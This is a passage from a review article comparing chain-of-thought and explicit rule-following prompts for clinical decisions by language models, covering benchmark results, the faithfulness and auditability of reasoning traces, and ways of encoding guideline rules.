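# Explicit rule-following versus chain-of-thought prompting in clinical reasoning by language models: accuracy and transparency

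## What the two kinds of prompt ask a model to do

Chain-of-thought prompting and rule-following prompting are two ways of getting a large language model to reach a decision about a patient. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the user asks the model to write out reasoning steps of its own choosing before it answers. In rule-following prompting, the user gives the model a written clinical rule and requires it to establish the facts the rule depends on and apply the rule's conditions in a set order. Medicine has many written rules, so a user could try either kind of prompt on many questions. The two may differ in how often the answer is right and in how much a doctor or an auditor can learn from the text that comes with it. A prompt that does better on one of these measures need not do better on the other.

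### Prompts, examples and chains of thought

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model, such as an instruction followed by a patient's record and a question. It may also contain worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model, sorted prompts by the number of examples in them, using names that are still used. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as will fit, which in 2020 usually meant 10 to 100. Examples can affect the content of an answer as well as its format. If the one example in a prompt shows how a clinician dealt with a missing test result, the prompt contains a policy on missing results, even if its author didn't intend one.

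Chain-of-thought prompting began as a change to the examples in few-shot prompts, which pair questions with answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, inserted a few sentences of working between each question and its answer. Eight such examples, written by hand, more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with plain prompts. In two control experiments, the model either produced a row of dots in place of the steps or wrote its steps after the answer, and accuracy stayed about the same as without them. So on these problems the steps helped because they had content and came before the answer.

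Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and fed the result back with a second prompt to get the final answer. With a 2022 version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The added sentence did not reliably improve accuracy on commonsense questions. Comparisons between prompts can also depend on the phrase used to get the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score without any reasoning was 12.7% with one such phrase and 54.3% with another.

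*To CoT or not to CoT?* later narrowed the claim. It reviewed over 100 papers, ran new tests on 14 models, and found strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. Applying a clinical rule is partly logic (recognizing that 15 is more than 13) and partly reading (finding the discharge score in the record), so the finding does not predict much about whether chain-of-thought prompting would help a model apply such a rule.

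### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to write out reasoning before its answer without being asked. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers had a model attempt each problem 16 times. They rewarded attempts for ending in the right answer and for keeping the reasoning between the required tags, then adjusted the model towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. The reward did not otherwise depend on the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the main released model, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

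Commercial models now normally reason in this way. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the company's current models reason before answering by default, and developers cannot turn this off on several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a similar page, recommends giving a model a clear goal and strong constraints "without prescribing every intermediate step". This is general advice to programmers, and a clinical rule is itself a constraint, so the advice settles little about medicine, even though it sounds close to the opposite of rule-following prompting.

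Asking a reasoning model to think step by step adds little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times each. The instruction changed average performance by 2.9%, 3.1% and −3.3%, and the answers took 20% to 80% longer. In 2022 a researcher could compare a model's answers with and without chain-of-thought. Some current models no longer allow that comparison because they always reason before answering, so a rule-following prompt adds its prescribed steps to free-form reasoning that happens anyway.

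### What a clinical rule is

A clinical rule leads from facts about a patient to a conclusion. Four sorts come up in this literature.

A quality indicator measures how well a hospital treats a group of patients. It has a denominator, the patients it applies to, and a numerator, those among them who received the right care or had the right outcome. One American indicator is the percentage of patients aged 18 to 85 with hypertension whose blood pressure stayed below 140/90. *A configurable method for clinical quality measurement through electronic health records* translates this indicator into computable form. *Reporting standards for guideline-based performance measures* calls for indicators to have an unambiguous numerator and denominator, a list of the data fields needed, and stated exceptions, such as patients who refuse the treatment.

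A score turns observations into a number. An eligibility criterion, such as an age limit or a laboratory value, determines who may enter a trial or receive a drug. A guideline branch is one decision point in a longer recommendation. In lung cancer, for instance, treatment depends on the stage of the disease, markers in the tumour and earlier treatment, with a different recommendation for each combination.

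Computers ran such rules long before language models existed. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* explains that the Arden Syntax stores each medical decision as a module with its context, conditions and action, while languages such as PROforma link many decisions into a sequence. These systems need the patient's facts as structured data, but much of a medical record is prose, which a language model might be able to read.

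### One patient, answered both ways

The running example in *CMQCIC-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese quality indicator that measures the share of patients with an intracerebral haemorrhage, a bleed inside the brain, who leave hospital with a better coma score or stroke score than they had at admission. The coma score, the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS), runs from 3 (deep unconsciousness) to 15 (full consciousness). The stroke score, the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 42 (the most severe stroke). One patient with this kind of bleed has a GCS of 13 at admission and 15 at discharge, but no recorded NIHSS.

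A free-form answer might read like this:

> The patient arrived with a GCS of 13, so consciousness was somewhat reduced, and went home with 15, the highest possible score. The discharge note describes a stable general condition. This is a clear improvement, so the answer is yes.

A rule-by-rule answer to the same question first fills in four clinical facts, each a single value that someone can check against the record, and then works through the conditions:

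1. GCS at admission: 13.
2. NIHSS at admission: not recorded.
3. GCS at discharge: 15.
4. NIHSS at discharge: not recorded.
5. Is the discharge GCS at least as high as the admission GCS? 15 ≥ 13, so this condition holds.
6. Is the discharge NIHSS no higher than the admission NIHSS? Without the scores there is nothing to compare, so this condition does not count as met.
7. One condition is enough. Yes.

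In symbols, the rule in steps 5 to 7 is

$$(\text{GCS}_{\text{discharge}} \ge \text{GCS}_{\text{admission}}) \lor (\text{NIHSS}_{\text{discharge}} \le \text{NIHSS}_{\text{admission}}) \rightarrow \text{True},$$

where ∨ means "or".

Both answers are right, and for this patient the second seems like a longer way of saying the same thing. For other patients, the two approaches could give different answers. Suppose a patient's GCS was 13 on both days. The indicator's definition requires a score "better than" the one at admission, but its title includes stabilisation as well as improvement, and the symbolic rule uses "≥", so the patient counts under the rule. A model reasoning freely from the word "better" would probably say no. If another patient's GCS rose from 13 to 15 while the NIHSS worsened from 4 to 9, the rule would return True because either score suffices, but a free-form answer could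 reasonably go either way. Missing scores raise a similar problem. Treating an unrecorded NIHSS as "not met" is harmless when the conditions are joined by "or", but if they were joined by "and", the first patient would have failed the indicator because a score wasn't recorded.

### Five degrees of constraint

Studies differ considerably in how much they leave to the model, and the two answers above are two points in that range. The term "rule-based" covers several arrangements that have little in common.

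| Degree of constraint | What the model receives | What sets the order of the steps | The haemorrhage patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | The record and a question | The model | "Did this patient improve in hospital?" |
| Rule with free reasoning | The record and the rule | The model | The indicator's wording, then "think step by step" |
| Rule with prescribed steps | The record, the rule and a procedure, in one prompt | The prompt | Four facts, then two comparisons, then the answer |
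| One question at a time | The record and a single question, repeatedly | A program | "What was the GCS at discharge?", and so on, with the program choosing each next question |
| Code applies the rule | The record and a list of facts to find | A program | The model returns 13 and 15, and code compares them |

When one prompt prescribes all the steps, the model can still skip a step or write the steps to suit an answer it was going to give anyway. A program that asks one question at a time prevents skipping because it does not ask the next question until the last one is answered. The model still judges each condition, though, and one wrong judgement near the top of a guideline tree (a guideline written as questions that lead to actions) sends the patient down the wrong branch. When code applies the rule, the model only reads the inputs. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) build such a system for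 cancer guidelines in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, where a rule executor written in ordinary program code chooses the branch. If the model misreads the discharge score as 5, the executor will correctly compare 5 with 13 but return the wrong answer.

### Rule content and rule procedure

A rule-following prompt differs from a prompt with no rule in two ways, so a difference in their results can't be credited to following rules alone. The rule-following prompt supplies rule content, which is the clinical knowledge in the rule, such as a threshold, a list of criteria, or the fact that an unchanged GCS counts as success. It also supplies a rule procedure, which is the prescribed way of applying that knowledge. A model that failed because it lacked the threshold might do just as well if given the threshold without the procedure.

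Every comparison between the top row of the table and any row below it has this problem. To isolate the effect of a procedure, an experimenter has to include the same rule, word for word, in two sets of prompts, then let the model reason freely in one set and prescribe its steps in the other.

Lu and colleagues tested how well small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, chose the right lung cancer treatment scenario. Every method received identical patient facts. Given only a list of the scenarios, the model agreed with the reference in 38.3% of cases. Adding the guideline's own rules for entering each scenario raised agreement to 59.5%, and with chain-of-thought added as well it was 58.3%. Code that applied the rules reached 79.9%. Just over half of the 41.6-point difference between the list-only prompt and the code, 21.2 points, came from showing the model the rules.

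Rewording a rule or adding worked examples can also change a prompt's content unnoticed. For example, replacing "better than" with "≥" when preparing a rule for the procedure changes which patients count. If the rule-following prompt has the reworded version and the free-form prompt has the original, the comparison mixes content and procedure even though both prompts include the rule.

A prompt can also set out a procedure without giving any rule. Wu, Chen and Chen (2023), in *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning*, told a model to summarise the findings so far, rank the possible diagnoses, and ask the question that would best narrow the list. The prompt included two example conversations showing this pattern, but it did not state which findings establish which disease. In conversations with patients played by a language model, this improved diagnostic accuracy by 15% over a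 standard prompt. The study belongs in the top row because the model has no rule to follow, even though the prompt constrains its steps considerably. The scale therefore works less well for studies without a written rule than for those with one.

### Accuracy, F1 and the size of a gain

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the answer is right. It can overstate a model's ability when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 haemorrhage patients improved, a model that always answers "improved" has an accuracy of 90% but identifies none of the patients who got worse or stayed ill.

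F1 is a measure of how well a model finds the cases of one particular kind. It combines precision, the share of the model's flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of the true cases that it flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose 10 patients did not improve, and a second model flags 8 patients as not improved and is right about 6 of them. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%, which gives an F1 of 67%. Its accuracy is 94%, only four points above the model that never flagged anybody, whose F1 for these patients is zero. F1 depends on which kind of case the model is meant to find, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind that was.

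A gain in accuracy can be given in percentage points or as a relative percentage. A rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 5 percentage points, or a relative gain of 10%. The two figures differ more when the starting score is low. Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy on MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, which is a gain of 61 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 345%. In their abstract, Wu and colleagues state only that accuracy improved by 15%, so readers need the two underlying scores to know which kind of gain is meant.

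### Readable, faithful and auditable traces

A model's reasoning trace is the written steps that accompany its answer, whether free-form or rule by rule. People praise traces as "transparent" or "interpretable" without distinguishing the three properties these words cover. A trace can have some of these properties without the others.

A trace is readable if a clinician can follow it, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. Language models are very good at writing readable traces, but readability proves less than soundness or faithfulness. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour that suggests how it might have reached an answer, but added that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They read 50 chains that had ended in a correct answer and found that two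 had reached it by coincidence, through faulty steps. The other 48 show only that the steps were sound, not that the model relied on them.

The free-form answer about the haemorrhage patient shows why. It cites the rise in GCS from 13 to 15 and also mentions a stable condition. The model may have relied only on the phrase about stability. To test this, one could change the discharge GCS in the record to 11 and leave the rest alone. If the answer is still yes, the scores did not determine it. The rule-by-rule answer could fail the same test, even though its steps are numbered.

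Auditability is the degree to which another person can check each step of a decision and locate an error. The rule-by-rule answer has an advantage here that does not depend on faithfulness. An auditor can check the two GCS values against the record and confirm that 15 is at least 13. If the admission score was really 3, the auditor can see that the mistake is in line 1. If every step is correct, the auditor has verified the conclusion for this patient, however the model reached it. Faithfulness still matters for predicting how the model will behave with the next patient, which the audit cannot show.

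When code applies the rules, the path it reports is the path it took, and as Lu and colleagues point out, identical inputs always produce the same path. The comparison of 15 with 13 is therefore both faithful and auditable. The model's reading of the record, which produced the two numbers, has no such guarantee.

OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its reasoning models but offers summaries. Anthropic also returns a summary, written by a different model, and many of its models hide the summary unless the developer asks for it. A rule-by-rule answer from one of these commercial models may be easy to audit, but it comes after reasoning that the auditor cannot read.

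## How free-form chain-of-thought performs on clinical tasks

If CoT prompting lowers a model's accuracy on a task, a rule-following prompt could beat it and still be no more accurate than direct answering, in which the model gives only its answer. So it also matters how CoT prompting compares with direct answering.

### Ninety-five models on clinical text

In the largest comparison of prompting with and without chain-of-thought (CoT), *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 language models on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages. Of these models, 82 (86.3%) scored lower with CoT than without it. The tasks come from BRIDGE, a benchmark built from health records, case reports and online consultations. They include classifying texts (by diagnosis, for example), extracting names and events, assigning codes, answering questions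 and summarising.

Each model received every case twice, with the same task instruction and text but a different closing directive. One version asked for the answer in a set format and added "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The other asked the model to work step by step and "PROVIDE DETAILED ANALYSIS BEFORE THE RESULT". The paper calls the first version "zero-shot", but "direct" is clearer because neither version contains a worked example.

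The researchers scored only the final answer. They used accuracy for classification and F1 for extraction, where a model had to recover an event with all its attributes. For question answering and summaries they used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. A model's overall score is the plain average of these scores over the 87 tasks, so a loss of two points doesn't mean that two more patients in a hundred got a wrong answer.

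Even the best models did worse with CoT. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest direct score at 44.8, lost 1.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both had direct scores of 44.2 and lost 2.1 and 3.5 points, respectively. Thirteen models gained, ten of them by less than a point and none by more than 2.2. Four open models tested on four more pairs of prompts had average losses of between 2.0 and 3.1 points, so the wording of the original prompts is unlikely to explain the drop.

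Wu and colleagues also report that weaker models lose a larger share of their score with CoT prompting. They sorted the models into five groups by direct score and found that the average loss rose from 5.8% in the strongest group to 9.9% in the weakest, with an R² of 0.973 (a value of 1 would be a perfect straight line). This is much less impressive than it sounds, because the line is fitted to five group averages, not 95 models, and the losses are relative. In points, the paper's model-by-model scores give an average loss of about 2.4 for the strongest fifth and 1.9 for the weakest. Weak models lose a larger share mainly because their direct scores are lower. The CoT prompt lowered scores by about two points on average at every level of ability, with a lot of variation between individual models.

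### Why the scores fell

One of the paper's explanations is that long reasoning is more prone to error. For four models, the researchers sorted the cases in each task by the number of words the model wrote before its answer, split them into ten equal groups, and compared CoT and direct scores on the same cases. GPT-4o's loss relative to direct answering grew from about 5% in the group where it wrote least to about 15% in the group where it wrote most. For MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, the loss grew from about 5% to 22%.

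Models presumably write more about hard cases. Comparing scores on the same cases only partly addresses this problem, because some cases may be easy to answer at a glance but hard to argue through, and here the model itself chose how much to write. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set the length instead. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for between 100 and 600 words of reasoning on medical exam questions and on questions about research abstracts. Accuracy rose until roughly 200 to 300 words and then fell. Because the experiment varied the requested length directly, longer reasoning probably can reduce accuracy, at least in this small model.

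Another explanation is that the reasoning drifts away from the patient's note. Wu and colleagues used a program to pick out the medical concepts in each note ($C_x$) and in each reasoning trace ($C_r$), and computed two measures:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}.$$

Suppose a note contains ten concepts and the trace contains eight, six of which are also in the note. Overlap is then 6/12, or 50%, and coverage is 6/10, or 60%. Overlap falls when the model adds concepts that aren't in the note, and coverage falls when it leaves out some that are. On notes where both were high, the CoT scores were better and the loss was smaller. But the direct scores were also better on these notes, which suggests that the notes were easier.

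The researchers also compared the words in traces that led to right and wrong answers. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in the wrong ones, and names of diseases and treatments in the right ones. Clinical rules are full of numbers, so it matters whether CoT causes these errors. The analysis can't show this because it included only CoT answers, not direct ones, and questions about laboratory values may be hard with either prompt.

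Finally, the researchers had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, check the traces of four models on three difficult tasks, one on predicting death in hospital and two on diagnosis. It looked for hallucination (a claim that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports), omission (leaving out a fact the task needs) and incompleteness (reasoning that breaks off or doesn't justify the answer). The last column of the table below gives each model's loss with CoT over all 87 tasks.

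| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Incompleteness | Loss with CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| MeLLaMA-70B | 27.5% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 3.0 |

A clinical expert checked a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of o3's error flags, though this doesn't show how many errors o3 missed. The expert also noticed models treating an old condition in the record as a current one, a mistake that would lead to a clinical rule being applied to the wrong facts.

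If these errors caused the loss, one would expect the model with the worst traces to lose the most. MeLLaMA-70B left something out of nearly nine traces in ten and lost slightly less than GPT-4o, which made the fewest errors. The error rates come from three tasks and the losses from 87, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that bad reasoning steps explain the fall in scores. (Whether a model relies on its written steps at all is a separate question, and the subject of a perturbation audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026).)

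The paper's own explanations are therefore all correlations or descriptions. None comes from changing the reasoning and measuring the effect on the answer.

### What the two prompts really compare

Many of the 87 tasks involve finding or restating information in a text, such as a drug name in a note, which requires little reasoning. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), summarising an earlier benchmark, notes that extra reasoning often helps little with simple factual retrieval and can make it worse. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in judging the feelings expressed in a text. A thinking mode, which lets a model reason before it answers, lowered scores in 14% of comparisons on recognising complex emotions and in 36% to 57% on simpler sentiment judgements.

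*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested how well models from the open Qwen3 family assigned standard disease codes to German tumour diagnoses. Thinking mode did not improve accuracy and often reduced it, while taking more than 100 times as long. Because it was so slow, the researchers tried it on only a tenth of their test data.

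Wu and colleagues do not report the effect of CoT for each type of task, so it is unclear whether their average combines a large loss on extraction with a gain on diagnosis.

Another difficulty is that the direct prompt forbids explanation. The direct prompts in the four extra pairs do the same in varying words. A doctor who simply asks whether a patient improved in hospital neither requests reasoning nor forbids explanation, and the study has no such prompt for comparison. Some of the loss may also be due to format. The analysis of concepts included only the models that gave a valid response to the CoT prompt more than 90% of the time, which implies that others did not. The paper doesn't report how many points were lost to invalid responses.

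The most serious problem is that some of the models reason whether or not anyone asks. Telling DeepSeek-R1 not to explain its answer does not stop it from reasoning first. Users can switch thinking on and off in Qwen3, as *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) notes, and the 95-model study includes both settings. Its scores for four of the Qwen3 models make an experiment that the paper does not discuss:

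| Qwen3 model | Thinking off, direct | Thinking off, CoT | Thinking on, direct | Thinking on, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14 billion | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 32 billion | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Asking for a written analysis lowered the score in every row, with thinking on or off. But switching thinking on raised the direct score in every row, and it did the same for the four other sizes of Qwen3 in the study, by roughly 2 to 6 points. So reasoning before the answer helped these models on the same clinical tasks when they reasoned as they had been trained to and the final response contained only the answer. The paper's title is too broad, because its data show that a prompted, visible analysis lowered scores, but not that reasoning in general did.

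### Calculations and exam questions

CoT prompting looks much better when the task involves arithmetic. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) has 1,047 patient descriptions, each with a quantity to calculate, such as a risk score. Models generally did better with CoT. GPT-4 got 20.8% right when it answered directly and 50.9% with CoT and a worked example, though the example also showed it how to do the calculation.

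Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed faulty cases from the benchmark and tested CoT without an example. GPT-4o, which lost 3.5 points on clinical text, improved here from 14.0% to 43.9% on equations and from 24.5% to 43.1% on scores that add up points by rule. The real gain is probably larger, because a direct answer needed only the right result, whereas a CoT answer also needed the right formula, the right values from the record and correct arithmetic. This stricter marking makes the results for small models hard to interpret. It may account for some or all of Qwen3-8B's fall from 29.2% to 16.5% on the rule-based scores.

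Even on medical calculations, giving a model the formula helps more than telling it to work in steps. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, corrected more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators and then added each calculator's formula and scoring rules to the prompt. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. With a prompt that also set out the steps for extracting the values and computing the result, GLM-4.6V reached 82.0% (six more correct answers in 1,100), while the related GLM-4.7 fell from 85.5% to 84.0% (four fewer in 275). The rule content therefore added about 30 points, and the procedure made almost no difference. Both models could run Python code, so they may have needed less help with arithmetic than most models.

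The evidence from exam questions is older, and CoT's effect is harder to isolate. GPT-4 achieved then-leading scores on medical benchmarks with Medprompt, which combines CoT reasoning with worked examples and a vote over several answers. The combined result doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. Wu and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which CoT did not consistently help with medical questions.

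The combination doesn't transfer reliably to clinical decisions either. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tried it on 36 published teaching cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 46.5% to 71.5%, but GPT-4o's score for choosing treatments fell from 71.0% to 50.2%. The score is the share of the correct options that a model selected, apparently with no penalty for also selecting wrong ones, so a prompt could raise it just by making a model select more options.

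### Does the instruction still matter for reasoning models?

By late 2024, Medprompt was already becoming less useful. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt without any special prompting, and that adding worked examples made o1-preview perform worse. Current commercial models reason by default, so the practical question is whether asking them to reason changes anything.

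CoT prompting seems to make little difference on clinical inference. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models 40 short clinical premises, each with a statement to classify as following from the premise, contradicting it or neither. The CoT prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning step by step. The direct prompt omitted this request but did not forbid explanation, which makes it a fairer baseline than the one in the 95-model study. With CoT, o3 scored half a point lower, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 5 points higher. Even the largest of these differences is small, equivalent to two items out of 40.

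One premise in the same study described a patient with severe kidney disease taking a full dose of metformin, a diabetes drug that is dangerous in that condition. The models answered about 92% of separate questions about the facts behind each item correctly. On the items themselves, where they had to use those facts unprompted, they averaged about 20% to 25%. Jullien and colleagues concede that their strict labels may hide partly sound reasoning. Still, the models evidently had knowledge that they did not apply, even when told to think step by step.

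Chain-of-thought prompting helped some models much more than others on a newer benchmark, *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the health data of 200 real people, with up to 500 days of readings from wearable devices for each person. Lee, Chen and colleagues changed only the closing instruction, from asking for a single letter to "Think step by step." Accuracy rose by 19.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 17.7 for GPT-5.4 and 18.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by only 1.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score with either prompt (72.9% with chain-of-thought).

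These gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, about two thirds of the questions require computation over the readings, such as finding the two signals that move together most closely, so one would expect CoT to do well. Second, the paper doesn't state whether the models' built-in reasoning was switched on. If it was off, the 20 points measure the difference between reasoning and not reasoning. If it was on, the CoT instruction greatly improved models that were already reasoning, which would contradict most of the other evidence. Any study that compares a rule-following prompt with CoT on a current model has the same ambiguity unless it reports this setting.

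Studies of built-in reasoning suggest that its value depends on the task and on how the model learned to reason. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), thinking improved the open model Gemma-4-31B by only 0.9 points on the hard part of HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations. After further medical training, the gap between separate thinking and non-thinking versions was 9.6 points. The same training barely changed the thinking version's scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

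Other clinical comparisons found less benefit from reasoning. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, reasoning models were slightly but not significantly better at diagnosis than non-reasoning models, and the best reasoning model solved 30 of 47 cases. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* reports that R1 wrote longer reasoning than Gemini 3 Pro but was less accurate on closed questions (86.4% versus 90.7%). Because the models come from different companies, the length of their reasoning may not explain the difference in accuracy.

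Most of the clinical evidence agrees with Meincke and colleagues' finding that the CoT instruction adds little, so a bare CoT prompt is a weak baseline on a reasoning model. On reading tasks, the instruction may even lower scores by a point or two.

Telling a model *how* to reason, as prompts that prescribe a diagnostic method do, may have a different effect from just telling it to reason. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel tested ten ChatGPT models in 2025 and 2026 on 45 real descriptions of symptoms. The models had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. One prompt told them to recall a typical case, imagine carrying out the usual decision and revise it if it would not work. Another told them to form an interpretation of the case and then question it. Without these prompts, o3 and GPT-5.1 Thinking were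 each 70.7% accurate. Accuracy rose to 75.1% with the first prompt and 76.2% with the second for o3, and to 74.7% and 72.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, although both models already reason before answering.

The study did not test a plain instruction to think step by step, so it can't show that the prescribed methods were better than that instruction. Much of the improvement came from the models recommending self-care more often. GPT-5.2 Thinking, however, recognised almost none of the self-care cases with any of the three prompts, and its accuracy stayed between 51.8% and 53.1%.

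## Writing a clinical rule in a form a model can apply

Clinicians write guidelines for other clinicians and leave out much of what their readers already know. Someone has to spell this out in the prompt before a model can apply a guideline step by step, and a mistake at this stage affects every patient the rule covers.

### From a sentence to conditions and facts

Yu and colleagues used a partly automatic method to rewrite the 76 quality indicators in CMQCIC-Bench, which has 785 cases. They added medical knowledge that the indicators left unstated, split each one into simple conditions, and listed the clinical facts that each condition requires. Experts then reviewed the result.

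The haemorrhage indicator relies on the unstated knowledge that improvement means a higher GCS but a lower NIHSS. The rule needs four facts, so the template has four blanks, which the model fills in for each patient.

Even a blank as simple as "GCS at admission" can be ambiguous. If a patient scores 13 on arrival and 9 three hours later, either number could be the admission score. An expert can specify once, in the template, which score to use. Otherwise, the model has to choose for every patient and may do so inconsistently.

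Some newer systems try to add the missing knowledge automatically. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes one in which a language model turns each section of a guideline into a small graph of questions and attaches definitions from a store covering the whole document. A faster model later receives each question with its definitions. This should help when a guideline defines a term far from where it uses it, but not when it never defines the term.

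Some sentences in clinical guidelines can't become rules. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a language model extracts the target population, condition, action and exceptions from each recommendation, and the pipeline discards any recommendation that has no concrete action or doesn't fit the pattern "if this, then do that". In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in cancer guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England and Wales. For example, NICE recommends that every regional cancer alliance have rapid access to a certain kind of scan, which is sensible advice but not a decision about a patient.

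### One small rule in several forms

Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, converted a headache guideline for family doctors into a tree of questions. Two of the questions form a small rule. A patient with a thunderclap headache, which reaches full intensity within seconds, goes to the emergency department. Any other patient has migraine if the attacks meet at least two of three criteria: they come with nausea, they come with sensitivity to light, or they interfere with activities.

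As if-else text, the rule looks like this:

```
If the patient has a thunderclap headache:
    Action: send to emergency department
Elif at least two of these are true:
      nausea during attacks
      sensitivity to light during attacks
      attacks that interfere with activities
    Action: manage as migraine
Else:
    Go to the next question
```

As a logical formula, with T for thunderclap headache and N, L and A for the three features in the same order, it is

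$$T \rightarrow \text{Emergency}$$

$$\neg T \land \big[(N \land L) \lor (N \land A) \lor (L \land A)\big] \rightarrow \text{Migraine},$$

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

Deng and colleagues store their trees in JSON, a text format that both people and programs can read. In a slightly simplified version of their format, the rule becomes two nodes:

```
[
  { "name": "Thunderclap headache",
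    "yes_action": "Send to emergency department",
    "no_node": "Migraine without aura" },

  { "name": "Migraine without aura",
    "criteria": [ "nausea during attacks",
                  "sensitivity to light during attacks",
                  "attacks that interfere with activities" ],
    "min_criteria": 2,
    "yes_action": "Manage as migraine",
    "no_node": "Next question" }
]
```

The second node tests whether at least 2 of 3 findings are present. This has to be a single node because a "yes" always leads straight to an action in this format, so separate yes-or-no nodes could not require two findings together.

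All these versions give the same answer for any patient whose features are known, but they are prone to different mistakes. The formula has to list every qualifying pair. That is manageable here, but "at least 3 of 7" would take 35 combinations, while the JSON version would still need only one number. The formula also has to state "not T" explicitly. In the if-else text and the tree, the order of the questions has the same effect, so swapping two nodes changes the rule even if the conditions stay the same.

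None of the versions covers missing facts. Suppose a doctor's note records nausea, rules out sensitivity to light and doesn't mention whether the attacks interfere with activities. The count could then be one or two. *MedDM* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) allows a third verdict, "unable to determine", which leads the model to ask the patient. In the logic language that Gupta and colleagues use, an unstated fact counts as false, so this patient would be classified as not having migraine. They warn that a gap in a real record doesn't mean the patient lacks the symptom.

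### Words or symbols

Whether a rule is written in natural language or symbols seems to make little difference to a language model's accuracy. Yu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71.12% with natural-language rules and 70.69% with symbolic ones, a difference that would amount to about three of the benchmark's 785 cases.

Even this small difference may not be due to the notation, because translating a rule into symbols can also change its content. This happened in the haemorrhage indicator, where "≥" replaced "larger than".

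If accuracy is about the same, the choice of format depends on who has to check the rule. Most clinicians can read the if-else text, but few would want to proofread the formula. Exact notation matters more in systems like those Lu and colleagues describe, which pass the model's output to a calculator or solver, because these programs need precisely stated conditions.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model (3 billion parameters) on the decomposed format, which means they trained it further on examples that keep the clinical facts apart from the reasoning over them. As with the comparisons of prompts, a higher score after training does not by itself show that the format helped, because worked cases can also teach the model what the indicators mean. To separate the two effects, the test would have to use indicators that were absent from the training examples.

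### When the model writes the rule

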